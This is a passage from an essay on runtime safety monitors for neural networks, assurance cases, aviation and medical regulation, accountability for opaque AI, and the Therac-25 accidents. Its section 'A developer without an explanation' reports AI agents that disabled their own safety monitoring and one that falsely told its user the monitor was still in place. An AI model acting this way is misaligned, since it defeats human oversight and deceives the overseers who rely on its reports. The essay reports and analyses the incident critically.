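The guarantee depends on the brakes working as assumed. On a wet road where they slow the car at only 3 m/s², a car that starts this procedure 53.4 m from the obstacle hits it at about 12 m/s. The engineer could design for the wet road, but the threshold would then rise to about 81 m and the monitor would often interrupt the network unnecessarily on dry days.

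This design can also make testing practical. Suppose the network takes the car to the edge of the safe region once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and brakes fail on one in 10,000 of those occasions. The car then hits something about once in 10 million hours. Showing that rate directly would take about 30 million hours of driving without a collision. Testing each part separately would take roughly 3,000 hours for the network and 30,000 trials for the monitor and brakes. But the trials have to resemble the situations the network gets into. If the network makes most of its mistakes in fog and the monitor also works badly in fog, trials in clear weather will make the car look much safer than it is.

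### When the monitor depends on the network

The calculation so far assumes that the monitor receives the correct gap. Suppose the gap comes from a learned vision system that overestimates distances by 20%. The system reports 53.4 m when the true gap is 44.5 m, so the monitor brakes too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, even though the proof is still valid for the reported gap. If engineers can show that the error never exceeds 20%, they can raise the threshold to about 64 m. But no margin helps if the vision system misses the obstacle altogether, because the monitor then has no gap to check.

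Engineers can avoid this by measuring the gap another way. A laser scanner times reflected light, so it can detect something solid ahead without recognising what it is. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex design to perception, notes that running extra copies does not protect against the correlated and design-level faults common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. Different sensors can still fail together, since heavy spray can affect both a camera and a laser scanner.

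*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, built several independent monitors for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line using camera images. The monitors estimated it using satellite positioning, conventional image processing to find the painted line, and measurements of acceleration. The system used whichever estimate had the highest confidence, and could slow or stop the aircraft. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to correct itself, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

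To create a dangerous network, the team trained one only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, then did the reverse. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. This is encouraging, but Cofer presented individual runs, not a success rate. He also asked whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. They could here because the system had a database of runways, but there is no such database of where pedestrians are about to step off the kerb.

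### Flight tests

Singletary and colleagues tested a monitor on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in September 2024. The monitor blended the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, instead of switching to it abruptly. The backup's share of control rose from 0 towards 1 as the aircraft approached a limit. The pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the monitor passed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while always leaving the pilot some control.

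The g-force result was less exact. With the limit set at 4 g, a pilot pulled back hard on the stick and the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g, which the mathematical model implied would not happen. Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the lag between a command and the aircraft's response. It did no harm, but it shows that the proof applies only to the model, which also left out the wind.

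On their own, fourteen successes in a row would show only, with 95% confidence, that the monitor fails in fewer than about one in five such tests. Most of the confidence has to come from the proof, with the flights confirming that the model is accurate enough. The monitor was also supervising a human pilot, not an AI system. This difference matters less because the proof covers any commands, but unusual commands from an AI pilot could still take the aircraft into conditions that the model describes badly.

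F-16s already carry a simpler system that rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a collision with the ground. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flights in which onboard software assessed hazards and commanded manoeuvres to avoid them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors, called out-of-distribution detectors, check the network's inputs instead of the vehicle's position. A network's test results apply only to inputs like those in the test, so these detectors are meant to warn when the inputs are different. The simplest use the network's own confidence, while others compare its internal activity with the activity that training examples produced.

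Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain why it isn't enough to check whether a system is within its declared operating conditions. Their example is a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the declared conditions, while a rare European sign is within them, but the network may have seen too few examples to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that appeared often enough in training. A detector that compares new images with the training data may well miss that last problem, because the sign resembles those in the data.

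The evidence on detectors is mixed. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found that networks' estimates of their own uncertainty get worse as the data differ more from the training data, which is when an independent check is most necessary. In another 2019 study, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to judge how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those they were trained on.

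False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images but also flags 5% of familiar ones. A camera taking ten images a second would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. Waiting for five flagged images in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm every 90 hours if the errors were independent, but they are not, because consecutive images look almost the same.

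Cofer's team used its detector only to help decide when the network could resume normal operation after the aircraft had slowed or stopped. The other monitors kept the aircraft on the taxiway. This seems sensible, because an error by the detector alone could not take the aircraft off the taxiway.

### Tasks without a simple check

A monitor needs a way to measure danger and a safe alternative to switch to. Many jobs people now give AI systems lack one or both. If a network reports that a scan shows no tumour, the only way to check is to make the diagnosis again. The hospital could send every scan to a radiologist, which would be safe but remove most of the reason for having the network.

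Open-ended text has the same problem, because nobody can write a formula that separates good legal advice from bad. A second language model can review the first one's answer, but Grosvenor and colleagues point out that it often has similar training and the same blind spots. Refusing to answer can also be unsafe, for example when a user asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach. Similarly, stopping a car on a motorway can be dangerous, and an airliner can't stop in flight.

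Engineers can still limit particular kinds of harm. Sha's example is a pump that lets a patient take morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. A limit on the hourly dose would work just as well if a language model were requesting the morphine. It would prevent an overdose, but it wouldn't help anyone notice that the patient needed surgery instead of painkillers.

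The same goes for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. A simple program can block payments above a set amount or prevent certain files from being deleted, but it can't check whether an email the agent is allowed to send is misleading. *GURU* describes an engineering system in which a rules program checks every consequential action by a learned model against fixed limits before the action takes effect, and conventional physics calculations determine the final decision. This works where physics can determine whether an action is acceptable. Most written work has no equivalent check, so engineers must rely on the statistical evidence, with its limits.

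### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators accepted the principle behind Simplex long before they had to consider neural networks. In Sha's example, an autopilot certified to level A, the most demanding, takes steering commands from a guidance system too complex to certify above level C. ASTM's *F3269-21* (2021), an industry standard, describes how to use runtime monitors to keep a drone's complex functions within safe limits. It also describes what evidence to give an aviation authority, and notes that no formally accepted guidance for certifying such commercial drones existed when ASTM wrote it.

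The European agency EASA has the most detailed plans for learned components. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to build systems that monitor whether the network's inputs match the declared conditions and whether its outputs and confidence are acceptable. Developers must then decide whether the remaining risk calls for an additional layer of protection, so a backup is not required in every case. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

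EASA's concept papers are not law, but the agency has applied them to individual projects through "special conditions", which are requirements written for one design. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with the human far away or absent. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) observes that there is still no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods would satisfy EASA's objectives.

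Other bodies have moved more slowly. Grosvenor and colleagues say the joint process standard from SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European industry bodies, is in development. The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan, not a set of requirements. It separates networks that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. NASA and the FAA have also sponsored research into runtime monitors as an alternative to the usual development process. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* tried this approach on a hypothetical electric aircraft.

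For nuclear plants, Grosvenor and colleagues report that the NRC, in a 2024 review, expects physics-based models in roles that matter to safety. In a rule it proposed in 2026 for very small reactors, the agency anticipates autonomous operation. Their paper opens by saying that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" a design like theirs. That is too strong, because the documents, as they later acknowledge, are a mixture of proposals, roadmaps and research and do not form a single certification regime. Grosvenor and colleagues work for the company that makes GURU.

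Road-vehicle standards leave more to the manufacturer. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a camera can't see in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance specific to AI. Under a United Nations regulation, authorities in Europe and elsewhere can approve an automated lane-keeping system as a whole, including any networks it uses. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, so no federal agency approves a driving network before it goes on the road. Waymo's cars carry passengers in California under state permits.

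Whether anyone has certified a learned component for a safety-critical function depends on the industry and on what counts as certification. No aviation authority appears to have certified a neural network for a function whose failure could be catastrophic. The likely candidates for the first European approvals, according to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, were a system that warns of runway overruns and another that detects nearby aircraft.

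The US Food and Drug Administration went further in April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, a network that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial at ten clinics, it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The agency limited its use to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. Patients with a positive result go to a specialist, and the others should be tested again within a year. There is no simple check on the network's answer, but the disease usually progresses slowly enough for a later test to catch some of the cases it missed.

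### Tying the evidence together

Engineers present all this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide such a case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For the car, the main claim might be that it won't hit a stationary obstacle at speeds up to 20 m/s in the declared conditions. That claim rests on several smaller ones:

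| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The brakes achieve 5 m/s² within 0.5 seconds | Track tests in the declared conditions |
| The monitor calculates the threshold correctly | Proof of the program |
| The network can't alter or delay the monitor | Separate hardware and analysis of timing |
| The reported gap is never more than 20% too long | Measurements on a representative sample of roads |

Setting out the argument like this makes its weakest point easier to find. Suppose each of the first three claims fails on at most one in a million occasions when the monitor has to act, and the claim about the gap fails on one in a thousand. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum, about one in a thousand. Further work on the proof would make almost no difference to that total, so the company should spend its money on a better way of measuring the gap.

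General-purpose AI models are much harder to fit into this scheme. Lee and colleagues explain that a traditional assurance case starts from a precise specification and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. Developers often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they argue that the model is no worse than whatever it replaces, which may never have been properly assessed. If another company supplies the model, it may also update the model without telling them, which could make an assurance case for the previous version largely irrelevant.

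Hodge and colleagues therefore want the case to include evidence that the system will stay safe in service. Monitors should record every breach of a requirement, and engineers should revise the case when its assumptions turn out wrong. If the car's brakes repeatedly achieve a deceleration of only 4 m/s² in the rain, for example, the 53.4 m threshold is too short for wet roads.

An assurance case can also hide a problem if the people writing it have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for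 more than 30 years.

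## Whether accountability requires understanding

Haddon-Cave criticised by name several of the people responsible for the Nimrod. They had misunderstood the aircraft, but they could have understood it, so their ignorance was no excuse. The four-step argument concerns systems that nobody could have understood. Its last step is that nobody can answer for such a system because nobody understands it. Whether that follows depends on what answering for something involves.

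### Reasons, fault and repair

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to select which chest scans a radiologist should read. The network does not select a scan that shows a tumour, and the patient dies. The family may want to know why the network did not select that scan, whether anyone did wrong in building, buying or using it, and who will make up for the harm.

Answerability means that somebody has to give reasons, in this case by telling the family why the network missed the tumour. Opacity directly hinders this, because even the developers don't know why it did. But if they know that the network misses 4% of tumours, that it does worse on small ones and that this one was small, they can say what kind of failure it was, though not why the network missed this small tumour and caught the next one.

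Fault depends on whether someone did less than they should have, given what they knew or could have found out. Opacity can excuse people, since we don't usually blame anyone for what they could not have foreseen. But it can also count against them, because a hospital that knows it can't predict the network's mistakes has a stronger reason to have someone check a sample of the scans the network rejects. The family might also establish fault without explaining the network, for example by showing that the hospital never tested it on scans from the hospital's own machines.

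Opacity matters least to repair, because the hospital can compensate the family without knowing why the network failed. However, some legal rules require a claimant to prove what went wrong, which is harder with an opaque system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people frequently confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook other parts of responsibility, such as answerability. A family that receives money but no explanation of what happened may reasonably feel that nobody has answered to them. Other patients also have an interest in that explanation, because it may prevent another death.

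The inference from "nobody understands a system" to "nobody can answer for it" is therefore fairly strong if answering means explaining a particular outcome, but weak if it means paying for the damage.

### Nissenbaum's barriers and Matthias's gap

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that accountability was eroding as organisations handed important work to computers. She identified four barriers to accountability, and Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) revisited them for machine learning.

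One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its programmers made mistakes, its engineers left out the hardware interlocks that had protected patients on an earlier model, and hospital staff had grown used to cryptic error messages. When so many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. Nissenbaum called this first barrier to accountability the problem of many hands. The second barrier is treating bugs as unavoidable, so that nobody is to blame for them. The third is blaming the computer, as if it had made a moral choice. The fourth is ownership without liability, where companies claim all the rights of owning software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

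Learned components make most of this worse. They add more contributors, including the people who labelled the data and the company that supplied the original model. A hospital that knows the error rate in advance can describe a missed tumour as one of the expected 4%, which sounds even less like anyone's fault than a bug does. A program that apologises in fluent English is also a far more convincing scapegoat than a machine that displays "Malfunction 54".

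None of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability is an inability to understand the system. The Therac-25's software was small enough for people to find its faults, and a hospital physicist and an operator reproduced one by entering the treatment data quickly. Accountability was still hard to establish. Nissenbaum's argument shows how organisations let accountability lapse and suggests they could stop doing so. It gives little support to the claim that accountability is impossible.

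In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knows enough about its behaviour and has enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition, and so does an operator who has read the manual. With a machine that learns, the maker and the operator may both be unable to predict what it will do, so there may be no one we can fairly hold responsible. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the gap grows as technologies become more complex and people become less able to control them directly.

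Fault requires people to foresee a risk, but not the mechanism behind it. A lift controller that keeps learning from the building's traffic might gradually stop answering calls from the ninth floor, so that a tenant having a heart attack waits ten minutes for a lift. Nobody could have predicted that behaviour, but the company would have known that a learning controller might develop bad behaviour of some kind, and it could have added a rule that no call waits longer than two minutes. It can therefore be at fault for leaving out the rule.

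This closes much but not all of the gap. Sometimes the machine will hurt somebody even though everyone took reasonable care over a small and worthwhile risk, and then nobody is at fault. This also happens with ordinary machines, but Matthias has good reason to worry that it will become more common as learned components take over more decisions. Society can still require whoever profits from the machine to compensate the people it injures.

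Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good character, well-trained judgement and a minimum of knowledge about what the system does. In their example, a security system's recogniser wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same recogniser controls a weapon that has travelled out of radio range, nobody can correct the mistake.

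They acknowledge that putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee control, since that person may understand the system poorly, react too slowly or trust the machine too readily. Their approach works well for the guard because the guard can check the answer independently. A hospital manager deciding whether to rely on the scan-reading network has no equivalent of the video. Good judgement there largely means asking for the right evidence about how the network fails, so it can't replace that evidence.

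### Bloomfield's two documents

Bloomfield's standard is that people who make such decisions should first understand the risks well enough to choose soundly and to answer for the choice afterwards. He generalises this from the safety principles of Britain's nuclear regulator. Understanding the risks requires much less than understanding every mechanism, so a manager could meet the standard for a network whose weights no one can interpret.

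Bloomfield worries that even this understanding is disappearing. Software can now generate safety arguments faster than people can absorb them, and readers can mistake a fluent document for a well-founded one. People also overestimate their own understanding, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, most of us think we know how a zip works until someone asks us to explain it step by step.

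He takes his account of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Someone who understands a subject can use what they know to reason, explain and act, rather than merely repeat it. Their account of the subject must be coherent and tied to evidence, and they must be ready to revise it. It need not be true in every detail. An engineer who assumes that a car's brakes always slow it at 5 m/s² is using a helpful falsehood. But understanding the brakes also requires knowing when that assumption is no longer good enough, such as on a wet road.

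To make this understanding visible, Bloomfield proposes two linked documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, is a structured argument that the available understanding is sufficient for one particular decision. An expert in the subject writes it and keeps it up to date. It would record:

- the evidence, and why it bears on the decision;
- the assumptions and deliberate simplifications, and why they are acceptable;
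- how the parts of the argument support one another, and how people have challenged them;
- the remaining doubts, including the possibility of something so new that the existing categories don't fit it.

It would also contain "designed friction", meaning pauses and prompts that make a reviewer work through difficult reasoning instead of accepting an automated summary.

Each participant, including the person who makes the decision, writes their own version of the second document, a Personal Understanding Statement. They set out what they understand about the system, the evidence for and against it, and their remaining doubts, and explain why that is enough. Bloomfield also wants reviewers to consider any unease they can't yet justify. The manager in charge of the scan-reading network might write that it missed 4% of tumours in a test on 5,000 of the hospital's own scans, that nobody has tried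 it with the new portable scanner, and that the hospital will suspend it if monthly checks find a higher miss rate.

A statement like that would help with the problem of many hands, because it records who claimed to understand what. It could also become a formality, and the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case would probably have signed it sincerely. Bloomfield therefore suggests testing reviewers, for example by having them review a plausible argument with a hidden flaw, retell a formal argument as a story, or defend their conclusion without automated help. These tests seem more valuable than the documents. Bloomfield calls the work preliminary, and trials are still to come.

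The proposal also changes how understanding relates to accountability. Under it, understanding the risks is a duty that accountable people have to others. A manager who approves the network without understanding its risks has neglected that duty and remains accountable, and a signed statement makes the failure easier to prove.

### Inscrutability as an excuse

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that complaints about black boxes are misdirected, because someone always chose a system's goals, decided how to test it and judged it fit for its purpose. Outsiders can examine those choices even when they can't follow the mechanism. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and how anyone knows that the system meets its requirements in practice. Kroll calls it malpractice when an organisation has no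 answers because it simply applied a learning method to whatever data it had.

Outsiders can also study a system's inputs and outputs. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, the secret formula for predicting reoffending. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool had rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll points out that this disparity follows mathematically if the two groups have different arrest rates and a given score must mean the same risk for everybody.

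For example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in the first and 250 in the second will be arrested again. Suppose also that in each group the tool flags 60% of the people who will be arrested again, and that 60% of the people it flags are arrested again.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will be arrested again | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 |
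| Flagged in total | 500 | 250 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Will not be arrested again | 500 | 750 |
| Share of these wrongly flagged | 40% | 13% |

The tool treats the groups the same by one measure and very differently by another. Someone chose which measure the tool should satisfy, and even without seeing the formula, the public can demand a defence of that choice. Kroll's argument is persuasive for this kind of decision, as Cofone's is for nH Predict.

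Kroll is less convincing when he treats nearly all inscrutability as a choice. It is a choice in the sense that nobody has to deploy a network they can't explain, but developers can't always build an explainable system that does the same job. OpenAI's readable language models needed at least 100 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. Kroll accepts that not all systems are easy to analyse, so his criticism applies more to organisations that use opacity as an excuse than to researchers who report it as a fact.

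Good reasons for deploying a system also don't explain its individual decisions. Suppose a bank's network refuses a woman a loan. The bank can tell her what the network is for, what data it was trained on and how often it is wrong. She wants to know whether it refused her because of her income, her recent change of job or a mistake in her file. Kroll doubts that a right to individual explanations would do much good, because an explanation can be plausible but wrong and can't show whether the system treats a whole group unfairly. Those are reasons to want more than individual explanations, but the woman still needs one to know whether to correct her file or wait a year and reapply.

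The bank could partly answer her by keeping an exact copy of the network and running her application again with one fact changed. Kroll considers it another form of malpractice not to make such reruns possible where they should be. If the network approves the loan once the bank corrects her income, the error in her file mattered. This works for a few facts at a time, but it does not establish that there was an acceptable reason for giving income so much weight.

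### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long relied on treatments they had evidence for but couldn't explain. The philosopher Alex London used this history in 2019 to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

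London adds that trusting explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would prevent the disease from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is as patchy as it is in much of medicine, a careful test of results deserves more trust than a plausible account of how something works, and that insisting on explainable models will lead to more deaths if those models are less accurate.

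London also replies to the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma. The prediction that they were less likely to die was right, given the intensive care they normally received. The mistake would have been to use a forecast of deaths under normal care to decide who needed that care. He concludes that hospitals should use a model only for decisions it has been tested for. That is sensible, though here the doctors noticed the danger because they could read the model.

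Drug trials are a hard standard for a network to meet, however, because they depend on the drug and its effects staying the same. A lithium tablet contains the same substance as it did in a trial thirty years ago, and human bodies have hardly changed. A network and the scanners that supply its images may change every month. London wants each model tested against normal care in a trial and audited again as conditions change. That answers the objection in principle, but a company that updates its network monthly won't run a new trial every month, so it will often rely on evidence about an earlier version.

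London notes that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, and that doctors already have to guess how much this matters. But doctors can use an unexplained drug safely partly because they can usually see it failing in time to act. A doctor who prescribes lithium can measure its level in the patient's blood and ask how the patient feels, then change the dose or stop. If the network misses a tumour, by contrast, the error doesn't show for months.

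A doctor can answer for prescribing lithium by citing the trials, the known side effects and the plan for monitoring the patient. People don't generally expect the doctor to explain first what lithium does to the brain. Someone can therefore give adequate reasons for using something whose mechanism they don't understand, provided they have the sort of evidence doctors have about lithium.

### Trusting a tested process

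Some philosophers have turned this into a general theory called computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend it for medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the process that produced it gives correct results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. The doctor needs signs that the process is reliable, such as verification and validation, tests of whether small changes in the assumptions alter the results, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

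Under this theory, it is hard to determine which process has to be reliable. Suppose the scan-reading network is right on 9,400 of 9,500 scans from fixed scanners, but on only 350 of 500 from portable ones. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%, but its accuracy on portable scans is 70%. A doctor looking at a portable scan could cite either figure truthfully, but only the second is a good guide. To choose it, the doctor has to know that the type of scanner matters. This knowledge is a form of understanding, though it concerns when the network fails rather than how it works. Without it, even a long record can justify the wrong level of confidence. The record also has to be long enough to reveal the rarest failure that matters, and for the most dangerous uses no realistic test is long enough.

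Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a program's reliability settles what a doctor should do with its results. Suppose a reliable program indicates that a frail patient of ninety probably has a slow-growing cancer. The patient may prefer no treatment. The doctor has to give reasons for the recommendation, and the program's reliability is only one of them. Reliabilism explains when a person may rely on an opaque system, but that person is still responsible for what they do next.

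### Whether people are any easier to explain

Human judgement is opaque as well. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. Language models' explanations likewise leave out hints that changed their answers. In 2018 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard, because they accept explanations from people that reveal very little about how those people decided.

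The argument works against the view that accountability requires a true causal account of each decision, since no judge or doctor could provide one. But when people give reasons, they make commitments as well as report causes. Suppose a judge says they refused bail because the defendant missed two earlier hearings. The judge may be mistaken about their own motives, but an appeal court can still check whether the defendant missed the hearings and whether that is a good enough reason, and lawyers can hold the judge to the same standard in later cases. Others can also question the judge further, overrule the decision or, in a bad enough case, remove the judge from office.

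A network can produce a sentence that looks like the judge's reason, but nothing binds the next version to it, and fining a network would be pointless. The organisation that uses the network can make the commitment instead. A bank could announce that it refuses loans to people whose debts exceed half their income, and invite customers to hold it to that. It would then have to ensure that the network follows the rule, by checking each decision with a simple program or by analysing the network. If the rule covers every case, the bank may not need the network, which is close to Rudin's argument for readable models.

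It can also be fair to demand better evidence about a machine than about a person when the machine can do more harm. One biased loan officer affects the customers of one branch, and a customer refused there may get a different decision at another. If a thousand branches use the same network, a customer it wrongly refuses at one branch will be refused at all of them.

### A developer without an explanation

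In October 2026 OpenAI had to account for behaviour it could not yet explain. It disclosed two cases in which AI agents doing routine work had weakened its internal safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had left the monitor in place. OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

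The company could only partly explain the behaviour. It described what the agents did and which instructions they had misread, and said it was making the monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for this behaviour. But it could not say why its models were inclined to behave this way, so it had little basis for predicting what else they might do. Investigators who relied on one agent's false denial would also have concluded that nothing was wrong, which shows why questioning an AI system is a poor substitute for questioning a person.

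Whether OpenAI is at fault doesn't depend on explaining why the agents acted as they did. An agent can switch off a monitor only if it has the access, and somebody decided what access to give it. That was an ordinary engineering decision, which OpenAI can defend or admit was a mistake. It may be defensible, since an agent that repairs software needs broad access to be useful. But the company can no longer call such behaviour unforeseeable, so it will have less of an excuse if another agent does the same. Putting things right is easier, because ABC News reports no injury to outsiders in these two cases and OpenAI can restore the monitoring without explaining the agents' behaviour.

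Three weeks earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had called for structured safety documents before developers continue any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on the most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. OpenAI therefore wants stronger evidence than it can yet produce, and it can answer for continuing to train and use its models only by arguing that weaker evidence is enough for the risks involved. Outsiders can assess that argument, and reject it, without knowing how the models work.

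### The version of the argument that survives

The original argument treats "answer for a system" as a single thing and makes it depend on knowing what the system will do. A defensible version concerns the decision to use a system for a particular purpose:

1. Anyone who puts a system to a use that could seriously harm people must have adequate grounds beforehand for believing that such harm will be rare enough to be acceptable.
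2. Those grounds may come from complete checking, analysis, operating evidence from similar conditions, evidence about how people developed the system, or a separate component that limits the harm.
3. For some systems in some uses, all the available evidence together is not adequate.
4. So nobody can justify putting those systems to those uses, and anyone who does so is at fault and should repair the harm that results.

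The third step concerns a particular system in a particular use, so engineers have to establish it case by case. The fourth reverses the original conclusion that lack of understanding leaves nobody accountable for the results. Lack of understanding instead becomes part of the case against whoever went ahead. If they had adequate grounds for going ahead and the system still hurts someone, there may be nobody to blame, though somebody may still owe compensation.

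When a bank refuses someone a loan or a court refuses someone bail, that person has a claim to reasons for the decision, and evidence that the system is usually right doesn't provide them. For such decisions, the organisation must also be able to show which facts decided the case and defend them as good reasons. If it can't, it shouldn't let the system make the decision, however accurate the system is on average.

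The first condition may be enough to separate acceptable uses of the scan-reading network from unacceptable ones. The hospital might have enough evidence to justify using the network to choose which scans a radiologist reads first, since a radiologist would still read the rest. The same evidence might be far too weak to justify using the network to choose which scans nobody reads.

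## How courts and accident investigators treat systems nobody can explain

After a system harms someone, outsiders usually have to rely on the organisation that built or ran it to explain how it works. If that organisation is sure its system can't be at fault, more people may get hurt before anyone looks for the cause in the system. This happened with the Therac-25, the radiation machine that Nissenbaum used to illustrate the problem of many hands.

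### The Therac-25 accidents

Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so the fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which they pieced together from documents. According to the paper, the machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing an electron beam at a metal target, and this beam was about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on while the target was out of the way, it hit the patient directly.

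On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a set of teaching notes, points out that the first safety analysis ignored the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it. AECL's analysts nevertheless put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying the figure.

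The first known overdose was in Georgia in June 1985. A hospital physicist later estimated the dose at 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a normal treatment. AECL said the machine could not have done it. After a second overdose, in Ontario in July, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, changed the design, and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In February 1986, four months after the Georgia patient sued the company, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused a patient's burns, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

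The explanation came from Tyler, Texas, where in March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software had already started setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it missed any correction finished within that time. One part of the program used the corrected entry and moved the turntable to its electron position, while another used the original entry and set the beam to X-ray strength.

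AECL's engineers again failed to reproduce the fault and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. The hospital put the machine back into use, and four days later the same thing happened to another patient. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out how to trigger the fault. AECL's engineers could trigger it only after the physicist told them to type quickly.

In January 1987 a different fault, which the Tyler repair did not address, caused another overdose at Yakima. During each set-up the program ran a routine repeatedly and added one to a counter each time. It checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which goes from 255 back to 0, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

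All six overdoses came from one model, and only 11 of those machines had been installed, according to lecture slides by Feitelson. The older Therac-20 turned out to contain the Tyler fault too, but its interlocks had cut off the beam, so a fault nobody knew about had blown fuses instead of harming patients. After the Yakima accident, American and Canadian regulators got AECL to correct the software and add independent hardware protection.

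The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as conditions the designers left out. An investigator who looks only for a broken part or a faulty line of code will miss these mistakes.

### Perrow's normal accidents

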